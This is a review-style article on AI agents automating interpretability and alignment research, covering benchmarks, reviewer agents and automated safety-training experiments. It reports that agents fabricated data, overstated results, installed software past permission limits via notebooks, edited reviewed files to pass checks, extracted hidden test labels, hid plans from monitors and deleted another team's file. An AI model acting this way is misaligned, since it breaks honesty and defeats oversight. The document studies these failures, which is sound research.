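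Another case study extends subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's apparently unrelated outputs. Mechanist trained a teacher model to give unsafe laboratory advice, had it answer safety questions, and kept only the answers that GPT-4o judged safe. A student model trained on those answers then gave unsafe responses to 48.6 per cent of a set of questions with images, compared with 20.3 per cent before this training and 18.3 per cent for a model trained on safe answers from an ordinary teacher. The comparison with the ordinary teacher makes the experiment well designed, but the result depends on GPT-4o having caught the unsafe answers. Wang and colleagues name the unsafe teacher as Qwen3.5-9B in one place and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in another. The discrepancy matters because subliminal learning experiments normally start the teacher and student from the same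 model.

The remaining study used Evo 2, a model trained on DNA. Mechanist found an autoencoder feature related to alpha helices, a common spiral shape in proteins, and strengthened it while the model wrote new sequences. The predicted helical content of the resulting proteins rose from 43.8 to 56.6 per cent, while strengthening a random feature did not have this effect. Strengthening the helix feature further produced more helices but far fewer valid sequences. The figures are predictions from another model, so nobody yet knows whether the proteins would fold this way in a laboratory.

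We can't tell from four successes how often Mechanist fails. In a broader test, Wang and colleagues gave it the main claims of 16 recent interpretability papers, without the papers or their code, and asked it to test those claims. They gave the same task to Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, and to AI Scientist, an earlier system for automated research. Human experts scored four aspects of how sound the work was. Mechanist got between 83 and 92 per cent on each, roughly 9 to 13 per cent more than Claude Code and 31 to 38 per cent more than AI Scientist.

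Mechanist's lead over Claude Code came partly from knowledge of the field. When one claim required a particular steering method, Claude Code used a more familiar one instead. It also steered with a fixed strength, while Mechanist tuned the strength on separate data. AI Scientist often used up its budget on missing software and misplaced files. Claude Code, a general coding agent, did much better than AI Scientist, which was designed for research, so getting code to run seems to matter as much as a research-like structure. Wang and colleagues still recommend that people set the goals and the standards of evidence.

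### Goodfire's agents

Goodfire has used agents to study individual neurons at a larger scale. Research agents wrote the neuron descriptions that Tigges and colleagues tested with a judge model. This test is sensible because the judge relies on the written description and can't benefit from anything the agent noticed but left out. Good scores could still come from neurons that are easy to describe as well as from good experiments. Giving the same judge one-shot labels for the same neurons would distinguish between these explanations.

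Goodfire had published its practical lessons a year earlier, in an October 2025 post by Mark Bissell, Michael Byun and Daniel Balsam. *You and Your Research Agent* distinguishes agents that write software from agents that run experiments. An agent that writes a program for lasting use can run tests to see whether it works, but no test suite can show an agent whether the conclusion of an experiment is right, or when to give up and accept a negative result. Most agents are better at software because it has more training data, demand and benchmarks.

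Their main practical advice is to let agents work in a notebook, a document in which a researcher runs code one piece at a time and keeps the results beside it. An agent can load a large model once and correct a small mistake without reloading it. With ordinary scripts, the agents reloaded everything after each error and left behind many nearly identical files. MAIA's developers had made a similar change. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes a successor that could reuse the results of earlier experiments, which the original MAIA could not. But notebooks also create a security problem. When permission settings stopped some of Goodfire's agents from installing software, the agents installed it through the notebook.

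Goodfire's agent, Scribe, received Evo 2, an autoencoder and the genome of the bacterium *E. coli*, with instructions only to find interesting features. It picked out one for ribosomal RNA that human researchers had already reported. Broad knowledge helps in this kind of work. A specialist in machine learning might see nothing special in the DNA triplets TAA, TAG and TGA, but an agent can recognise them as the signals that end a protein.

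The agents' mistakes mostly made results look better than they were. When a bug or a blocked download stopped an agent, it might invent data and plot the trend it expected. Some agents described poor results as "meaningful signal", or highlighted the one input in 100 that worked. Others accepted 100 per cent accuracy that came from an error in their own code. Goodfire had other agents review the work, during or after the experiment. In one case, GPT-5 found a mistake in an experiment by Claude Sonnet 4. Bissell, Byun and Balsam expected many of these faults to fade as models improved, but ten months later Wang and colleagues still assigned one of Mechanist's agents to check that results came from real runs.

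Goodfire also found that running several agents on the same question is often worthwhile, although agents writing the same software get in each other's way. Agents studying the same question tend to try different approaches, and agreement between them is a form of replication. If they run on the same model, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent laboratories, because they may make the same mistakes.

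Running more agents also gives people more results to check, and Goodfire says human review is the main limit on scaling this work. Unread experiments do less harm than unread software, because a researcher can ignore them, whereas a programmer may have to build on code that nobody understands. But a researcher who wants to rely on an agent's explanation of a neuron still has to check it.

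## How reliable agents' explanations are

Researchers can check an agent's explanation in several ways, and the results can disagree. Suppose an agent reports that a neuron responds to Portuguese text and makes the model write Portuguese. A researcher could see whether an expert who studied the neuron reached the same conclusion, or check whether the description predicts how strongly the neuron fires on new texts. The researcher could switch the neuron off, or add its output vector, to test whether it makes the model write Portuguese. They could also rerun the agent's code to see whether it produces the reported numbers.

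No single check is enough to confirm an agent's explanation. An expert who reviews it may be wrong. A neuron can fire on Portuguese even if later layers don't use its output, so accurately predicting when it fires doesn't show that it affects what the network does. An intervention may work for a reason other than the one in the explanation. Rerunning code that measures the wrong thing can produce the same misleading number every time.

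### Matching published explanations

Researchers often test agents on questions that people have already answered. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash et al., 2026) does this with six published circuit analyses. One concerns how GPT-2 finishes sentences such as "When Alice and Tom reached the station, Tom handed a ticket to", where the answer is Alice, the name that appears only once.

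The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.1, received the list of components in each circuit and had to work out what each one did. It made about 14 tool calls per component. Claude then grouped the components by function, and GPT-5 judged whether the descriptions matched the published ones.

The agent came fairly close to the published analyses but rarely matched them perfectly. A one-shot system, in which Claude received a fixed set of results and could not run more experiments, did about as well, which could mean that the agent's own experiments added little. However, Haklay and colleagues also found problems with using published explanations as the standard.

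Some of those explanations were doubtful. One paper had described an attention head in the small model Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token. In 150 other passages, the previous token received the head's highest attention score only 42 per cent of the time. An agent that rejected the published label would lose marks, perhaps wrongly.

Claude had also memorised at least one of the answers. Without running any experiments, it could list by layer and number the heads in the circuit for sentences like the one about Alice and Tom, and explain what each did. During the test it never mentioned recognising the task and mostly avoided the original paper's terminology, so its reports gave little sign that it had memorised the answer. In other tasks it could often guess a plausible explanation, because researchers have studied only a few kinds of circuit in detail.

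To find out how much Claude relied on memory, the researchers mixed its experimental results with randomly shuffled versions of them:

result shown = (1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

Claude's accuracy fell sharply once α passed 0.7, so Claude was using the results. If it were only reciting the paper, it would have stayed accurate even at α = 1, when the results are pure noise. The small drop at lower values is harder to interpret, because Claude may have filled the gaps from memory or the real pattern may still have been visible. At α = 0.6, a word with a real score of 0.8 would still get at least 0.32 on every prompt, while the noise would raise the scores of different words each time.

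Haklay and colleagues also propose a measure that needs no published answer. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's predictions. The size of the change therefore serves as a distance between the heads. For each head, let a be its average distance from the others in its group and b its average distance from the nearest other group. Then

score = (b − a) / (the larger of a and b)

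A head with a = 0.2 and b = 0.5 scores 0.6. A negative score means the head would fit better in another group. Across five tasks, random groups averaged between −0.28 and −0.18, and the published groups scored between 0.02 and 0.21. The agent's groups averaged between −0.13 and 0.07, better than random in every task but worse than the published ones.

This measure avoids the problem of memorised answers, but it tests only how an agent groups the heads. An agent could group them perfectly, describe every group wrongly and still get full marks. Two heads that the model barely uses would also look interchangeable, even if they did different things.

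### Circuits with a known answer

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) uses 84 small transformers that earlier researchers built to carry out known programs. One transformer outputs the running fraction of tokens that are "x", so the input "c, x, a" gives 0, 1/2 and 1/3. An MLP layer marks each "x", and an attention head averages the marks. Because the programs are known, the correct role of all 163 components is known too, and an agent is unlikely to have read about these circuits.

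The agent, HyVE, observes a component, forms a hypothesis and tests it with an intervention, trying up to three hypotheses. It then chooses one of five labels for the component, describes its role in words and infers what the whole circuit does. Two AI judges scored the descriptions and the inferred tasks, and the lower of the two judges' scores counted.

| Model running HyVE | Correct labels | Description quality (0 to 1) | Correct tasks | Code runs without errors |
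|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

The label scores are less impressive than they look, because an agent can probably infer much of the answer from the type of component. The benchmark has 43 attention components and 120 MLP components, and it also has exactly 43 components labelled "aggregator" or "router" and 120 with one of the other three labels. If the labels do follow component type, an agent could score 64 per cent without running an experiment by calling every attention component an "aggregator" and every MLP a "mapper". The descriptions are a better test, and even the best models scored below 0.6 on them.

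The three stronger models nearly always formed hypotheses that followed from their observations, but they had more trouble testing those hypotheses. In a sample of 17 components, human raters gave GPT-5.4's planned tests 1.71 out of 2, the highest score, but almost half of its code runs failed. Claude's code usually worked, but its plans scored only 1.24. One agent guessed that a layer detected spam by combining information from earlier tokens. Part of its test was to switch off a neuron and see whether performance fell, which could happen whether or not the layer combined anything.

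Without testing, the share of tasks identified correctly fell from 83 to 69 per cent for Gemini and from 75 to 65 per cent for Claude. But an agent can reach the right answer without good evidence. On 31 of the circuits, Khan and colleagues compared HyVE with Claude Code, which ran the same Claude model without a set procedure. Both identified the task about 77 per cent of the time, but Claude Code intervened on the network in only 15 cases. In 12 it relied on observation, and in the other four it guessed from the example inputs and outputs without loading the network.

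Khan and colleagues also tried HyVE on ten components that earlier research had linked to adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model. Claude explained eight correctly and two partly. Gemini, which had been best at identifying tasks in the small networks, got one right and seven wrong. It often treated a correlation between a component's output and the answer as causation. These results cover only one circuit, but they suggest that success on small artificial networks is a poor guide to which agent to trust on a real one.

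### Searching 131,072 features

In both of these studies, people told the agent which components to explain. In *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, September 2026), agents had to find the right component themselves. Given a concept such as Portuguese or tax filing, an agent looked for the best match among the 131,072 features of a sparse autoencoder for one layer of Google's Gemma-2-9B-IT. It wrote its own test texts and saw which features they activated before submitting one. The benchmark covers 20 concepts, and ten agents each attempted every concept three times.

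Three scores compare the agent's choice with a feature that experts chose. Rank measures how prominent the feature is. If r is the feature's average position when all features are sorted by how strongly they fire on text about the concept, then

rank score = 100 × 2r(expert) / (r(agent) + r(expert))

Selectivity depends on the AUROC, which is the probability that a text about the concept activates the feature more than a text that isn't about it:

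selectivity score = 100 × (2 × AUROC − 1)

Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 and a score of 0. The steering score measures how much more the model expresses the concept when researchers steer it with the feature's direction than when they don't steer it or use a random direction.

| | Rank | Selectivity | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' features | 100 | 98.9 | 57.8 |
| Best agent on each measure | 75.4 (Claude Opus 5) | 92.9 (Kimi K3) | 31.5 (Grok 4.6) |

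The best agents were nearly as good as the experts at finding features that distinguish a concept from other text, but their features were much worse at steering. A feature can therefore detect a concept well and still have little influence on what the model writes. The result doesn't show that agents are bad at causal experiments, because they couldn't try steering before they submitted a feature. The experts also had an advantage, because some of their features came from public presets for steering.

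The comparison with experts can also undervalue a good answer. For Portuguese, GPT-5.6 Sol found a feature that separated the test texts perfectly and steered slightly better than the experts' feature (88.8 against 85.0). But the feature it found fired weakly, so it ranked about 49 times further down and got a rank score of only 4. Its overall score was 64, against 95 for the experts' feature. The two features might be equally useful for detecting or producing Portuguese.

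Other low scores reflect real mistakes. When looking for a Portuguese feature, Claude Opus 5 compared the same sentence in several languages, then chose a feature that fired at 3.8 on the Portuguese version and 4.5 on the English one. Another agent, GLM-5.2, chose a feature for clinical symptoms that fired at 70 on a medical history without any symptoms, and dismissed this in its report as negligible. Both agents had already collected the evidence against their conclusions, so more experiments might not have helped. Claude showed better judgement when it tested a possible feature for cats. The feature fired at 32.9 on sentences about cats but at 44.0 on "Copycat killer", so Claude concluded that it detected the letters "cat" and rejected it.

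### Activation oracles and simple reading

Agents might explain models better with tools that put a model's internal state into words. One such tool is the activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) reported in *Activation Oracles* that oracles matched or beat the best existing interpretability methods on auditing tests.

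Adam Karvonen also led a later study, *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), which found no such benefit. The team collected surprising behaviour from models' replies to mostly ordinary prompts and used an agent to find its causes. For example, when Gemma-3-27B explained a short program, 26 of 30 replies gave the wrong range for a function that produced random numbers. After the agent renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", only 1 of 30 replies contained the mistake. Gemma had apparently relied on the names instead of following the arithmetic.

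Experiments like this provided the correct answers for a prediction test. Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation and a proposed edit to the prompt, then estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. In one condition it had only the conversation. In the others it could also question an activation oracle, read descriptions from a natural language autoencoder (a model that describes activations in words), or see which sparse autoencoder features were active.

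None of the tools helped. Across 1,294 predictions about Gemma, under a range of settings, they changed the AUROC by between −0.012 and +0.004, and none of these changes was distinguishable from zero. The result was similar when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions. Claude Fable 5 spent a night trying to improve the prompts and settings, but this did not help either.

The tools did influence the predictions, but the misleading clues cancelled out the helpful ones. Their output usually mentioned the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour without connecting the two. When an edit changed the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's output explicitly stated the cause only 0.6 per cent of the time. An agent that can already read the code learns little from a report that Gemma is representing "maximum" and "range".

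Karvonen and colleagues think the earlier tests were easier because they used planted behaviours, which Minder and colleagues found leave obvious traces. For example, a secret word may be active inside the model even though it never appears in the conversation. With ordinary behaviour, the cause is often visible, but it is hard to tell which of many details matters. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues add in *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) that oracles tend to be vague and to make things up. Oracles are also hard to evaluate, because they may reconstruct the prompt from the activations and answer from that.

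The negative result covers only tools that read activations. The researchers excluded ablation and steering because an agent could use them to approximate the experiment it was supposed to predict, and they did not test descriptions of individual neurons. In practice, anyone with access to a model could make the edit and see what happens. Interpretability tools matter more when no simple edit would reveal the cause, for example when a model may suspect it is being tested but doesn't mention it. The study doesn't show how the tools perform in such cases, but their failure on questions with checkable answers is a reason to be cautious about trusting them on questions whose answers can't be checked.

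### Rerunning the research

Even a convincing report may not match the experiments behind it. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) introduces MechEvalAgent, which checks for this by comparing a project's plan, code and report, repeating the experiments, and testing whether the findings hold for new data or another model. The researchers tried it on 30 interpretability projects. In ten, an agent tried to replicate published research, and in ten more it investigated open questions. People wrote the remaining ten.

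More than 90 per cent of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check, and 80 per cent failed at least one coherence check. These figures make the research look worse than it was, because the checks covered minor faults such as repetitive code and counted some errors that the research agent soon fixed. A project also failed a check if it failed in any of MechEvalAgent's three runs. If each run wrongly failed a sound item 5 per cent of the time, at least one of three independent runs would fail it about 14 per cent of the time.

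Some faults were serious, though. One agent concluded that the evidence "strongly supports" its proposed circuit, although the circuit's performance was −4.2 per cent of the full model's. Another called a circuit important even though removing it had only 0.73 times the effect of removing random components. A third measured its main result on the first 20 examples without saying so. The human projects had problems too. One paper reported how well its method withstood attacks, but the published code did not include the attacks.

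Three of the researchers checked the same projects by hand, one person per project, and found 87 problems. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these and 51 that the researchers had missed. If the people and the agent had searched independently, we would expect both to have missed about 15 more. The real number is probably higher, because subtle problems are likely to be hard for both to spot.

MechEvalAgent agreed with the human reviewers on more than 80 per cent of the checks. Versions that could read only the report, or could read the code but not run it, agreed on about 45 per cent on average. This is a strong argument against judging agents' research by their write-ups alone.

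In *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk about this project, Chenhao Tan agrees with Goodfire that reviewing agents' work is now the bottleneck. Tan gives the example of an agent that claimed to validate a circuit but only checked whether a component was on a list. Human reviewers needed an average of 2.2 hours per project, so one person could review about 18 in a 40-hour week, far fewer than agents could produce. MechEvalAgent usually took less than half an hour to review an agent's project and about an hour to review a human's.

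However, an automated reviewer also needs checking, and Tan says nobody yet knows how to do this well. In early runs, MechEvalAgent sometimes edited the files it was reviewing so that a project would pass, despite instructions not to. Bai and colleagues nearly eliminated this with stricter prompts, and also restricted its access to the files.

### The dead salmon

Code can run without errors and still find a pattern where there is nothing to explain. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis reported that activity in parts of the salmon's brain predicted the emotions in the pictures. The analysis had compared so many points that some matched by chance.

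*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes similar results from neural networks. Its own example uses BERT, an older language model, with random weights, so the network had learned nothing. Some of its internal measurements nevertheless correlated "significantly" with whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative. Other researchers have obtained plausible explanations of random networks from probes, sparse autoencoders and circuit-finding methods.

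Agents make this problem worse because they can run so many tests. Suppose they test 10,000 neurons for a link to deception at the usual 5 per cent threshold. Suppose also that 100 of the neurons have such a link, and that each test has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real one. The agents will find 80 real links and 495 false ones (5 per cent of the other 9,900), so 86 per cent of the links they find will be false.

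The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. A neuron then counts only if a result as strong as its own would occur by chance less than 5 times in a million. This removes nearly all the false findings but also most of the real ones. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict. It sorts the p-values (the probabilities of getting results at least as strong by chance) from smallest to largest, finds the last one that satisfies

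p(k) ≤ (k / 10,000) × 0.05

where k is its place in the list, and accepts every result up to that point. On average, no more than about 5 per cent of the accepted findings will then be false.

Agents can also retest the 575 apparent discoveries on new text. With four times as much text per neuron and a threshold of 5 per cent divided by 575, they would keep most of the real links:

| Method | Real links found, out of 100 | False findings |
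|---|---|---|
| 5% threshold | 80 | 495 |
| Bonferroni | 4 | 0.05 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 11 | 0.6 |
| 5% threshold, then a strict retest on new text | 76 | 0.04 |

These figures are averages for independent tests with normally distributed errors and real links of equal strength. Retesting works so well because experiments on networks are easy to run, and the agents need extra data for only a small fraction of the neurons. But the corrections must account for every test an agent tried. If it tries 40 versions of a test and reports only the best, its result needs a correction for all 40. An automatic record of every experiment, including the failures, would make it possible to count them all.

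Statistical corrections can't help if the pattern is real but has nothing to do with learning. A network with random weights has learned nothing about spam, but one of its neurons may happen to respond strongly to the word "free". That neuron will fire more on spam than on other email, however much text the agent tests. The description "fires on 'free'" would predict its activity well, and switching the neuron off might also change the output.

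*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends repeating an analysis on a randomised copy of the network. If a probe detects spam with 70 per cent accuracy in the trained network and 65 per cent in the random one, training accounts for only 5 of the 20 points by which the probe beats guessing. Researchers can also randomise a single layer to narrow down where a pattern arose, or use a copy from partway through training to narrow down when. An agent could run these controls for every explanation with little extra work.

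A trained network may also support several explanations at once. Suppose two separate paths can each produce the right answer. An agent that switches off only the first path sees no change and concludes that the network relies on the second, while an agent that switches off only the second concludes the opposite. Both agents can reproduce their results, and both explanations would pass a comparison with a random network. Switching off both paths together would reveal the mistake, but the agents may not think to try it.

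Careful human researchers face the same difficulty. Barez and colleagues describe a series of studies on how small networks learn group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic. One team published an explanation in 2023, another proposed a different one in 2024, and a third then showed that both were incomplete.

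## Agents doing alignment research beyond interpretability

Alignment research aims to make AI systems behave as their developers and users intend. Interpretability is one part of it, and another is training models out of bad behavior, such as deceiving people. Automated alignment research means giving this work to research agents.

An agent's work is easier to trust if a measurement can show whether it succeeded. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) calls such tasks "outcome-gradable". *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) separates "crisp" tasks, such as proving a theorem, from "fuzzy" ones that have no clear criteria for success. People can still judge some fuzzy tasks reliably, such as whether a photograph contains a bus. Human judgement is systematically flawed on others, such as deciding what a set of experiments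 implies about a model's honesty, and the paper calls these "hard to supervise".

Anthropic has published two large experiments with automated alignment researchers, both on outcome-gradable tasks.

### A weak model teaching a strong one

In the earlier experiment, Wen and colleagues asked agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 to find ways of training a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. People will face a similar problem if they have to supervise AI systems that are smarter than they are. The weak model had 0.5 billion parameters and the strong one 4 billion, and the main task was to pick the better of two chatbot replies. The agents tried to raise a measure called "performance gap recovered" (PGR):

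PGR = (score with the method − weak model's score) / (score with correct labels − weak model's score)

If the weak model scores 60 per cent, the strong model scores 80 per cent after training on correct labels, and a new method gets it to 75 per cent, the PGR is 15/20, or 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents working in parallel reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. The agents progressed faster when each started from a different broad research direction, because otherwise they soon converged on a few ideas. One method, with a PGR of 0.93, used a probe, a tool from interpretability, to look for a direction in the strong model's internal state that separated true from false. It then gave more weight to training examples on which the probe and the weak model agreed.

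The 0.97 is probably too high, because the agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked and so could learn from the test set. They also found ways to game the score that none of the researchers had predicted:

- On maths problems, they noticed that the most common answer was often correct, which let them ignore the weak model.
- On coding problems, they worked out which AI model had written each solution and which models were usually right. They also wrote tests and ran the solutions to see which ones worked.
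- They trained with many random seeds, the arbitrary numbers that start a training run, and kept whichever scored best.
- They discovered hidden labels by changing one answer at a time and watching whether the score rose.

On a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, an agent could learn every label in about 1,000 submissions by changing one answer at a time. The agents did this for the five answers they were least sure of. Limiting submissions stopped the gaming only when the limit was as strict as around ten across hundreds of hours of work.

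Because of the shortcuts in maths and coding, the researchers used only the chat task for the main search, then tried two of the resulting methods on the other tasks. The best method worked on both, and the other worked only on maths. They also tried a high-scoring method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It gained half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect they had not drawn out the model's preferences well enough, but the result is a reason not to assume that a method found on small models will work on large ones.

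### Ten alignment failures

In August 2026, Chen and colleagues gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 a wider range of problems, covering ten kinds of model failure: sycophancy, jailbreaks, prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a document), power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success) and concealing uncertainty. For each failure, the agents tried to improve an open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters.

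Four agents first surveyed the published research. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, sharing their results. For each attempt, an agent wrote a short paper describing its method before seeing any results, so it could not change its explanation afterwards. A monitor, also built on Claude Opus 4.8, checked that the code matched the paper and did not use benchmark data or copy answers from a stronger model. The agent then had about 30 minutes to run its training on one H200, a high-end AI chip.

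Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. A method's score on each benchmark was the fraction it closed of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these scores. A method that closed 90 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would have an ordinary average of 60 per cent but a geometric mean of zero, so an agent could not succeed by fixing only the easy cases.

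The best methods closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, according to Anthropic. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw. The methods the researchers selected for further testing still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. These methods also reduced bad behaviour in nearly all tests with Petri, a tool in which one AI model holds difficult conversations with another and a judge rates the second model's behaviour.

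Using several benchmarks seems to have been essential. When agents optimised only one prompt injection benchmark, the winning method closed 70.9 per cent of the gap on it. On two related benchmarks, it closed 2 per cent of one gap and widened the other by 11.9 per cent.

The evidence that the methods preserved the models' other abilities is weaker. Chen and colleagues rejected a method only if it clearly lowered a model's score on general knowledge, maths or following instructions, and their samples were too small to detect drops of less than about 11 to 13 points. Scores for following instructions fell with all ten reported methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points with five of them. The methods may therefore have made the models noticeably less useful, although the check ruled out a collapse.

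In another experiment, twelve agents spent a week trying to reduce ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once in a model with 32 billion parameters. The highest-scoring attempt got 48 points for safety, but the researchers rejected it because the model refused too many harmless requests. The best attempt that passed all the checks got 22, so without the check on refusals the agents would have appeared more than twice as successful.

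Chen and colleagues also tried the approach on a far more capable model. Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the slightly stronger Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 had closed 65 per cent of the safety gap, compared with 72 per cent for the released version of Opus 4.8. The best method used only about 2,400 training examples. However, these scores come from the Petri audit, which the agent was optimising for, so they do not show that its model would be nearly as safe as the released version in ordinary use.

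### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had each written a paper on at least one of the failures. These people had worked on technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average. They could spend up to eight hours on each idea, and their proposals covered seven of the ten failures. The agents searched for an average of 6.4 hours before their best method beat the best human idea, which it did on all seven.

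The participants were well qualified, but the comparison favoured the agents. Each person submitted a written proposal, which Chen and colleagues implemented. The agents could see results, fix mistakes and try again for up to two days, but the participants could not. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the check on general abilities and improved the safety score, though some of those ideas might have needed only a small adjustment.

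The agents' score was also the best of about 150 attempts. If 150 methods were equally good and random error typically moved a score by 5 points, the highest score would be about 13 points too high. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap and people closed 20 per cent. But the agents' figure is an average of the best results from several runs, while the human figure is an average of six proposals. Anthropic also says the agents' best method did 20 per cent better than the best human one, which suggests that the best human proposal closed between 60 and 70 per cent. Chen and colleagues do not treat the result as a direct comparison. It is better evidence that agents can test many ideas cheaply than that they outperform people. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, while the human researchers received $150 an hour.

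Starting from human ideas did not help the agents either. Thirty runs that began with a human proposal did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. In a test on jailbreaks, giving five agents five different human ideas made their early attempts more varied, but the agents converged within about 20 methods and ended up no better. This seems to conflict with Wen and colleagues' finding that different directions helped. The difference may be that their agents received broad directions instead of finished proposals.

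The agents still depended heavily on human research. All of them could read the survey of published methods, and 98 per cent of their proposals for reducing sycophancy used one published technique, which trains a model on its own non-sycophantic answers. The experiment suggests that an extra human idea adds little once agents have read the literature, at least when they have a clear score to improve.

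### Errors that reviewers miss

Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, worry about research that has no such score. They consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps show that the next is safe. People, and later the agents themselves, would combine the research to estimate the probability that the new model is scheming, meaning secretly pursuing goals of its own. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this estimate could be badly wrong even if no agent tries to sabotage the work.

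Researchers cannot safely test a dangerous model by giving it the chance to do serious harm. They have to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests and probes of its internal state, and then judge what the results imply about its behaviour elsewhere. In most sciences, later experiments expose mistakes of judgement, but here developers might release a dangerous model before anyone found the mistake.

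Combining the evidence is also difficult. Suppose each of ten studies has a 30 per cent chance of missing a scheming model. If their errors are independent, all ten will miss it about once in 170,000 cases. But suppose all ten rest on the same assumption, and every study will miss the model if that assumption is false. If the assumption has a 10 per cent chance of being false, the chance that all ten miss the model is at least 10 per cent. Agents that share weights and training data are especially likely to share assumptions. Chen and colleagues' study has some of this weakness, since Claude models proposed the methods, checked the code, conducted the Petri audits and judged the results.

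Human research has hidden errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect agents' errors to be harder to spot. Agents may make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model that it is being tested. They may also produce more work than people can review carefully, or eventually make arguments that people can't follow.

Bowkis and colleagues' most convincing reason for thinking that automated research could fail is that training on human approval mainly removes the errors that people notice. Suppose an agent makes 100 errors, of which reviewers would catch 80. If training removes nine-tenths of those 80 and none of the other 20, 28 errors remain, and reviewers will miss 20 of them. The work is much better overall, but the share of errors that escape review has risen from 20 to 71 per cent. Bowkis and colleagues do not measure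 how often this happens, so their argument does not establish how likely automated research is to fail in this way.

Chen and colleagues cite this argument as a reason to begin with benchmarks, since persuasive writing is less likely to affect a benchmark score than a reviewer's judgment. But people still have to decide whether a good score on a deception benchmark means that a model is honest.

### Where interpretability falls

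Interpretability includes both kinds of task. Many of its claims imply a result that an experiment can check, such as what will happen when a researcher switches off a neuron. The hard judgement usually comes afterwards, when someone uses that result to draw a conclusion about the model's safety:

| Task | What an experiment can score | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Describing a neuron | Whether the description predicts its activations on new text | Whether the text includes the situations that matter |
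| Explaining a circuit | Whether changes to the circuit have the predicted effects | Whether the explanation leaves out something important |
| Auditing a model | Whether an agent finds a fault that researchers planted | Whether natural faults are as easy to find |
| Ruling out deception | Whether a probe detects known lies | Whether finding nothing means that the model is honest |

Agents are therefore fairly well suited to describing hundreds of thousands of neurons, but much less suited to declaring a model safe based on those descriptions. Bowkis and colleagues list probes of a model's internal state among the substitutes that require this kind of judgement. An agent could measure a probe's accuracy perfectly and still draw the wrong conclusion from the probe about a future model.

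Even on measurable tasks, scores become less reliable when agents optimise for them. For example, agents rewarded for passing Tigges and colleagues' detection test could learn to write overly broad descriptions. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that scoring each description on several tests that reward different things, and keeping another test hidden from the agents, would partly address this.

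### How often agents cheat

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. As Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes the test, cheating includes tampering with the scorer or crossing a boundary to reach a goal. One agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was using. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, gives the figures for Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash in this table:

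| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

These rates are averages over 25 scenarios, and rates on other tasks can be very different. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on hacking challenges and found that 37.1 per cent of their apparent successes involved cheating, such as searching the internet for published solutions. Strict warnings cut the overall rate of cheating from 33 to 8.5 per cent, but four models cheated more after a warning. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found cheating in all five models it tested on cyber tasks, and that most did not admit it when asked.

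Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of their agents' 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. In 26 cases, an agent reran the same method, hoping to get a better score by chance. In others, agents copied a benchmark's format or tried to hide a forbidden plan from the monitor. Only one of the 39 attempts ranked in the top three for the failure it addressed, and none became a reported result. The researchers found these cases partly by reading the agents' written reasoning. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that they caught most of the cheating, because Claude Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such plans in its reasoning, but warns that future models might not.

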